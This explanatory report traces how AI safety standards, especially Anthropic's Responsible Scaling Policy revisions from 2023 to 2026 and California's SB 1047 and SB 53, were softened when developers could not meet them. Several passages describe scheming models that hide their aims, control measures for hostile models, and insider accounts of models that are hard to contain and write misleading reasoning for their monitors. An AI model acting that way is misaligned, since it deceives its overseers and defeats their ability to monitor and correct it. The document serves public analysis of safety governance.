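# Pressure to redefine or lower safety standards that no developer can meet

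## What an unmeetable safety standard is and how one gets softened

An unmeetable safety standard is a safety requirement that no regulated party can currently meet, or show that it meets. Such requirements have long existed in environmental, transport and workplace law, and AI companies have more recently written some for themselves. Many are later changed. Softening is any change to a standard's text, interpretation or enforcement that makes the standard easier to meet. Erosion is softening caused by pressure rather than by new evidence about the risk.

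Safety rules take two basic forms. An outcome standard, such as a limit on how much mercury a factory may release into a river, requires a result and leaves the means open. A process duty requires steps, such as planning, testing or reporting, whatever result they produce. A factory that must test its wastewater monthly and file the figures complies by doing so, even if the figures are very bad. Unmeetable standards are nearly always outcome standards, since almost anyone can run a test or file a report.

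Some outcome standards concern events too rare for a track record to show that a system meets them. If a system runs for n years without an accident, the usual statistical rule puts the 95% upper bound on its yearly accident rate at about 3/n. Demonstrating a yearly rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million accident-free years. A developer can instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles all use safety cases, but there is little clarity about what one would look like for the most advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy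 though able to do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

AI companies set their own safety requirements in published policies called safety frameworks. A framework specifies which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which stronger safeguards it calls for when a model reaches a given level of these capabilities, called a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, described its framework as a set of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could assist in creating biological weapons, the company should add stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic switched on one such tier of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, so a demanding standard is not necessarily unmeetable.

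### Why a standard can be out of reach

Sometimes the technology does not exist. The best-known AI example comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without restrictions. RAND set out five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
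- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state agencies.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". The level requires eight independent layers of security, formally verified hardware and a completely isolated network for storing the weights, and some of the equipment has yet to be developed. RAND left out measures that would need novel research, so by its account the remaining work was mostly engineering. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from an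 industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They also name an unsolved research problem, detecting data that a sophisticated adversary has doctored before it enters a model's training.

Other safeguards exist but would be ruinous to adopt. Disconnecting a computer from outside networks is easy, but an AI company that did this with all its models would lose the customers who reach them online. Even for models that stay inside the company, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights within single buildings and carrying large transfers between buildings on encrypted physical media, which they concede may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would greatly reduce productivity.

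A standard may also be impossible for any one firm to meet alone but achievable by an industry, or by an industry and a government together. Anthropic wrote that the strongest safeguards it had envisaged, such as high robustness against misuse by states, might be impossible "without collective action". For example, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks on staff are enough against foreign intelligence services, and companies may need new legal authority to go further. Incentives also limit what a single firm will do. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromised AI system could do, so it will buy less security than society needs.

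Finally, a developer may meet a standard but be unable to prove it. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real volunteers and equipment could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a safety case in form. Its argument about misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, has eight main claims, one of which is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a certain kind of catastrophe. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

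Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk. Outside review has so far added limited assurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR, working only from the company's report. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

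### Whether developers will reach the bar in time

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered several of these obstacles together in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. He defined a high-assurance safety case as an auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, with a total risk over the company's lifetime of perhaps 0.25%. He estimated that if companies built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work within four years, there was less than a 20% chance they would produce such cases for it.

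On security, he thought the safety case would very likely require SL5, which no company was likely to reach in four years, especially without crippling its productivity. On alignment, a developer would have to deal with scheming, in which a model hides its own aims while appearing cooperative. Even if the evidence on scheming came out about as favourably as one could hope, which he thought perhaps 15% likely, he would still put the chance of scheming near 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would require further evidence that favours safety by about 13 to 1. That evidence might come from control, the monitoring and restrictions that keep even a hostile model from doing damage. But he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold gain from control would be infeasible without making a company uncompetitive. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, adding the equivalent of six years on optimistic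 assumptions, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves.

Greenblatt did not expect companies to stop when the case failed, because the pause would have to last many years and a firm that paused alone could no longer compete. He also thought that a relatively careful firm often should not pause, because it could use its strongest models to reduce the danger from other developers' models. He expected the heads of less careful firms to reason the same way about their own firms.

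These probabilities are one informed person's estimates, and they assume a four-year horizon and no government-imposed pause on everyone. The security half has held up so far. In December 2026, nearly two years later, security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's third level, according to the *Financial Times* story summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the assessors had no access to its internal systems.

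By then the companies' own employees had doubts too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on November 24 that many of them no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them, which makes it harder both to make a model safe and to prove that it is. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not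 make it safe. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what staff believe than of what the models do. Those beliefs are still relevant because staff at these companies would have to write the safety cases.

### How the wording gives way

A strict outcome standard might require a developer to show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. If the developer's honest best estimate for its new model is one in a thousand, it may not run the model at all. Any of eight changes to the rule would help the developer.

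| Move | The rule afterwards | What the developer could then lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the harm | "The developer must show that the yearly chance of its model killing 10,000 people without human instruction is below one in a million." | Sell a model that would help a terrorist build a weapon, because there a human gives the instruction |
| Raise the threshold | "The developer must show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a hundred." | Release the model now, and later one that is almost ten times as dangerous |
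| Switch from total to marginal risk | "The developer must show that its model adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of catastrophe that other developers already create." | Release the model if rivals already offer the same dangerous help to the same people |
| Add "reasonable" or "feasible" | "The developer must bring the yearly chance of catastrophe as near to one in a million as is reasonably feasible." | Release at one in a thousand, after showing that any better safeguard is missing or too expensive |
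| Replace the result with a process | "The developer must publish a method for estimating the yearly chance of catastrophe, and follow it." | Follow the method, publish the answer of one in a thousand, and release |
| Postpone | "From January 1, 2031, the developer must show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a million." | Run any model it likes until the end of 2030 |
| Exempt | "The developer must show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, except for models it uses only internally." | Put the model to work on its own research and show nothing to anyone |
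| Stop enforcing | The text stays the same, but the regulator announces that it will bring no cases until better tests exist. | Nothing new: release remains unlawful, but the regulator will not punish it |

The effect of the marginal-risk wording depends on how much the dangers from different companies' models overlap. If ten companies sell models that would help the same poisoner equally well, withdrawing one changes almost nothing, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the total risk stays the same. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, independently of what happens at other companies, a tenth model with a one-in-a-thousand risk adds nearly all of that risk to the total. The new wording then doesn't help the developer, provided the regulator calculates marginal risk correctly. Greenblatt rejects the lower figure even where dangers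 do overlap. If a company's AI would have carried out a takeover, he holds the company responsible for the whole risk, even though a rival's AI would have done the same, much as three people who shoot a man at the same moment have each committed murder.

Adding the word "feasible" lets a developer defend running a model by citing the lack of an adequate safeguard, which under the original rule would have kept the model switched off. Raising the number may achieve less than expected, because Greenblatt considered bars of 1% and 5% and thought that even the 5% case would probably need SL5. An exemption for internal use would cover the arrangement that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026, in which the strongest models never leave the company. Thiergart and colleagues regard a company close to fully automating its AI research as a primary reason to have SL5, so the exempt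 model could well be the one most worth stealing.

Softening a standard can be justified, because the people who wrote it may have guessed badly. If the experts who think SL3 measures would stop every attacker turned out to be right, a regulator could drop the SL5 measures without reducing safety. If careful laboratory trials found that a model gives novices no real help with a pathogen, its developer would have good reason to relax the matching safeguards. Actual changes tend to have mixed motives. When Anthropic restructured its framework in February 2026, it cited ambiguous tests, an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements that are very hard for one company to meet. The first reason concerns evidence, although ambiguous tests do not show that the risk is lower than previously thought. The other two are forms of pressure. The company also said that it could have defined its higher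 safety levels so that compliance was easy, but had declined to because this would defeat their purpose.

Even people who agree that a standard is unmeetable, and agree on the reason, part ways over what to do with it. They hold one of four positions:

- Lower the standard to what developers can meet.
- Keep it binding, even if work must stop until somebody can meet it.
- Keep it as a stated goal, with no penalty for missing it, beside lesser duties that do bind.
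- Require good process in place of a safe outcome.

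## How AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework by an AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By March 2026 eleven other companies had a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had revised its own policy eight times by July 2026 and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare them. Over those revisions, it has mostly replaced its promise to keep risk acceptably low with a promise to report how high the risk is.

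### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set safeguards for storing and releasing models that posed a given degree of danger. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" or "delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with the safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

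Anthropic wrote that complying with the higher levels could take research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence that a model is safe was "generally not possible today". Its launch announcement gave the example of ASL-4, which might require researchers to examine a model's internal workings and show from them that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. The framework therefore contained an unmeetable standard from the start, and the pause was to apply if the standard remained unmeetable.

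Two other provisions made the policy harder to weaken. Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so it would set each threshold before it had a model close to reaching it. It also said in a footnote that it would measure a model's danger against sources such as search engines but not against other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

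Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, after a year in which it had broken some of the policy's smaller rules. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that one set of tests was not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer for further scaling. It judged that neither lapse posed more than minimal risk. The new version lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical buffer. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

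Version 2.0 also loosened some requirements and added others. Self-replication no longer automatically triggered ASL-3, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first described did not warrant those safeguards. The company added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It also widened its escape clause from an "extreme emergency" to any case in which a rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

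### Two changes before ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Under its 2023 promise, it should have defined its ASL-4 tests by then, but it had withdrawn that promise on March 31, in version 2.1 of its framework. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, but did not specify the safeguards for it. In May Anthropic still planned to describe its ASL-4 standards in a future update, and Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined them.

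The second change reduced the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect a model's weights against. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the standard to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, required it to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

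Anthropic counted as "sophisticated" any insider who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. An ordinary engineer with the right login who copies the weights for money therefore falls outside the standard, even though the main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. The standard had already narrowed once. In 2023, ASL-3 security had to make theft significantly expensive even for states, but by version 2.1 it no longer covered state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

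Anthropic argued that the biological danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards in general, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate research, its worry was sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic cited no new finding for it, and it would have applied equally well in March, when version 2.1 kept the stricter wording. Version 2.2 still described every Anthropic model as subject to ASL-2, so the company activated ASL-3 at most 17 days after narrowing the standard.

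The pause commitment was still intact at this point. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards or equally good stopgaps in place, it would withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable ability until the security was ready. Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", but nine months later it wrote that the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action.

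### Version 3.0 and what replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite. The old policy was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The new one lists, in two columns, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the entire industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry recommendations.

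The columns can differ widely. For models that could help a well-supported team develop novel biological weapons, the standard in the industry column is a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks meeting it would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model, and policy advice for governments. For cruder weapons, the columns are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

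Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy began with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors were lax, while the new one begins with modest safeguards, which it raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though it weakened its promise of stronger ones later. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

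Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on rivals' models and safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether they are met.

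Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from an implied pause its biggest change. He added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself. Anthropic could indeed revise the policy, but outsiders had reason to form that impression, because Anthropic had advertised the pause as a commitment and had refused, in a 2023 footnote, to treat rivals' models as an excuse.

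In the new policy, Anthropic cited ambiguous tests, hostile politics, requirements too hard for one company to meet, and competition. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It chose to weaken the promise openly instead of redefining the higher levels to require less, which makes the change unusually easy to judge.

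In return, Anthropic undertook to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must assess the overall risk and explain whether and why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also undertook to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that small added risk to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Version 3.0 required outside review only for reports that cover a highly capable model and leave out important information. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will in effect be "grading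 its own homework".

The other new duty is to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments", and says it will strive to avoid making one less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. That promise covers only goals that were never binding. The early record is respectable. By April 2026 the company had launched what it called moonshot research projects in security and finished a study of how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside hackers it pays for the same work. It finished this work in October, almost three months ahead of target, though it had claimed only moderate confidence of solving the research problem. The jailbreak goal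 required a result, whereas Anthropic could meet the moonshot goal just by starting projects.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In April, it stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It did pause the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by allowing the Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not the policy requires one, and by requiring Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

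Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model crossed it by significantly helping a moderately resourced team that had expert backing. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, which is harder. But the new wording includes weapons as damaging as COVID-19, while the old wording covered only far more damaging ones. A model might therefore cross the new threshold earlier or later than the old one, depending on whether the limiting factor was its skill or the size of the potential harm.

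Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, limited who sees the full Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted text. Anthropic now guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because some material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. This weakens a check that version 3.0 relied on, since staff with the full text could object if the public version hid too much. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version.

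### The threshold for automating AI research

The threshold Anthropic has rewritten most often covers models that could take over or greatly speed up AI research. Such models might make every other danger arrive faster than developers can build safeguards.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), AI R&D-4 | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
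| 2.2 (May 2025), AI R&D-5 | A model that can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities | Have at least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and probably write an affirmative case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |
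| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help | The same as in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same replacement of staff, or progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | The same as in 3.0 |

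By early 2026, the requirements attached to Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold were close to applying. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place, so what remained was the affirmative case. In it, the company would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and present evidence on the models' abilities, their alignment and the safeguards around them. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

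On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than its predecessor.

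Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the single threshold in version 3.0 matches how Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5. So the company kept only the threshold that models would reach later, and replaced its requirement for ASL-4 security with a list of projects and reports.

Version 3.0 kept some of the affirmative case but dropped the obligation to reach an acceptable level of risk. It introduced a category for AI systems in a position to sabotage an AI company's work, and recommended that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not do so. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation, and the long argument about misaligned models in its August 2026 Risk Report does much of what an affirmative case would have done.

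Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then defined what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years of such progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic said on its website that this revision did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

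The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. If progress without AI tools would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, this would count as a doubling under version 3.1, because two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold. It would not count under version 3.4, because ninefold only matches the earlier rate, and Anthropic would have to see or expect a gain of about 81-fold. The company reasoned that in such a case AI might just keep offsetting a slowdown, whereas the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also replaced the condition that the trend "could lead to" further acceleration with the condition that further acceleration "seems likely".

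The reasoning is plausible, but the revision took effect one week before July 15, the date of the models that METR considered when it reviewed the August Risk Report. In that report Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

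In documents for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the November 10 documents, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On November 9 it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold by itself. That judgment is compatible with the later finding because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. Zinner defends that rule because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. He also notes that Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

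Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold leads to the projects and reports in the table, several of which Anthropic had already begun or finished. It also requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Under version 2.2, a finding that AI was dramatically accelerating AI progress would have required at least security against state-level thieves. The disputed security reviews that the *Financial Times* described in December placed Anthropic at least one level below that standard. If the reviewers were right, the old policy would have left the company to pause, use its escape clause or immediately rewrite the rule. The comparison is inexact because the old threshold concerned a particular model's capabilities, while the November finding rests partly on a forecast.

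Williams and Freund report one argument for the rewrite that fits these events well. If crossing a threshold brings a pause or very costly safeguards, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. Anthropic declared that it had crossed this threshold early, based on a forecast, after it had made the consequences minor. The public learned of the acceleration sooner than it might have, but the declaration did not automatically trigger a stronger security standard.

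### Telling learning from erosion

A company may revise its safety rules because it has learned something or because it is yielding to pressure, and it will usually say it has learned something in either case. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish the two reasons.

Timing matters because a company has more to gain from softening a rule just before it binds. Timing is an imperfect test, though, because an approaching deadline also makes people read a rule closely and find real mistakes in it. The direction of changes is informative over several revisions, since a company that follows the evidence should sometimes find that a rule was too lax. The stated reason for a change is evidence of learning if it concerns how large a danger is or how well a test measures it, and of erosion if it concerns cost, rivals or politics. Finally, it matters whether a company that softens one rule adds another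 that limits the same danger or only offers information about it.

| Change | What was about to bind | Direction | Anthropic's reason | Added in return | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | The testing deadline, just missed by three days | Softer | Frequent testing crowded out better testing | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Mostly learning |
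| Self-replication stops triggering ASL-3 (October 2024) | Nothing evident | Softer | The ability does not warrant ASL-3 | A threshold for AI research | Learning |
| No promise to define the next level's tests early (March 2025) | ASL-3, within two months | Softer | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade | Leans towards erosion |
| New threshold for help to state weapons programmes (March 2025) | Nothing evident | Stricter | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | Not applicable | Strengthening |
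| ASL-3 security excludes insiders with access to weights (May 2025) | ASL-3, within 17 days | Softer | Theft by staff adds little risk | A general promise to improve later | Leans towards erosion |
| Pause and stronger security become conditional (February 2026) | Higher safety levels, not yet reached | Softer | Ambiguous tests, politics, rivals | Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Erosion, openly declared |
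| AI R&D-4 disappears (February 2026) | The affirmative case | Softer | Only the general reasons for version 3.0 | A sabotage category and Risk Reports | Erosion, partly offset |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons leave the list (February 2026) | Nothing evident | Softer | None | Nothing specific | Unclear |
| Research threshold gets a fuller definition (April 2026) | Nothing evident | Mixed | Readers found the old wording ambiguous | Not applicable | Mostly learning |
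| The Trust can request outside review (April 2026) | Nothing evident | Stricter | None | Not applicable | Strengthening |
| New wording for novel weapons (May 2026) | Nothing evident | Mixed | It tracks the danger better | Not applicable | Unclear |
| Research progress must also double the old record (July 2026) | The Risk Report on the models of July 15 | Softer | A steady pace does not show runaway progress | Nothing specific | Unclear |
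| Fewer staff see full Risk Reports (July 2026) | The same report | Softer | Secrecy in a growing company | Public notice of every redaction | Leans towards erosion |

Nine of the thirteen changes made the policy easier to satisfy and two made it stricter. The count depends on how one divides the revisions, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain. Some of it could reflect honest learning, because the people who wrote the 2023 policy were guessing about models that did not yet exist and may have guessed cautiously. It is harder to explain why so few of their guesses about safeguards turned out too weak, given that models improved faster than many expected over those three years.

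Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework is the clearest case of erosion, mainly because the company was candid. Only one of the reasons it gave concerned evidence, which was that the tests were ambiguous. On its own, that ambiguity would support keeping the safeguards or tightening them.

The motive for the insider change is harder to judge. Anthropic's stated reason was entirely about risk, but the timing was more suspicious than that of any other revision. Proof that its security staff had reached the same view well before ASL-3 was approaching would largely remove the suspicion. The timing of the July change to the research threshold also looks bad, but Anthropic declared the harder threshold met four months later, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to avoid ever declaring it.

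Nearly all the changes since February 2026 that tightened Anthropic's framework concern who may see and review the company's reasoning, while most of those that loosened it concern how dangerous a model may be or how well the company must guard the model. Williams and Freund fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

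## How AI laws came to require published plans instead of safe outcomes

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not a law. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The laws the two states ended up with omit this prohibition. They require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let each developer decide how safe its models must be.

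### California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. According to CalMatters (2024), he wanted the law to require the safety testing that AI companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later versions covered only those that also cost over $100 million to train.

The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. Few developers could honestly have done this for a frontier model, because they would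 have had to rule out abilities in a model that did not exist yet. But a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it took further precautions.

By April, the California Legislature had amended its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) so that it would "authorize" the determination instead of requiring it, and had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The test was the same, but the new name made clear that a developer who passed would only get lighter duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed adding independent audits from 2028 and removing the exemption, so that every covered developer would have the full duties.

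By the summer, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Opponents at Caltech objected that it was "virtually impossible" to show that every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings, a think tank, agreed that nobody could show this, but pointed out that the bill did not require it and explicitly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

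Wiener nevertheless changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that backed the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. The same amendments limited fines to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, and dropped a planned new regulator. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then cautiously favoured the bill, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

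The new phrase shifted attention from the model to the developer's conduct. A company could argue that it had taken reasonable care if it had run every test a careful competitor would run, even if the results left it unsure whether the model was safe. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, still contained an outcome standard. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The prohibition also covered internal use for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Audits were to start in 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

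Meta argued that the bill would "stifle AI development in California". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he had raised concerns about which models it covered. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

Newsom signed California's *SB 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also report critical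 safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

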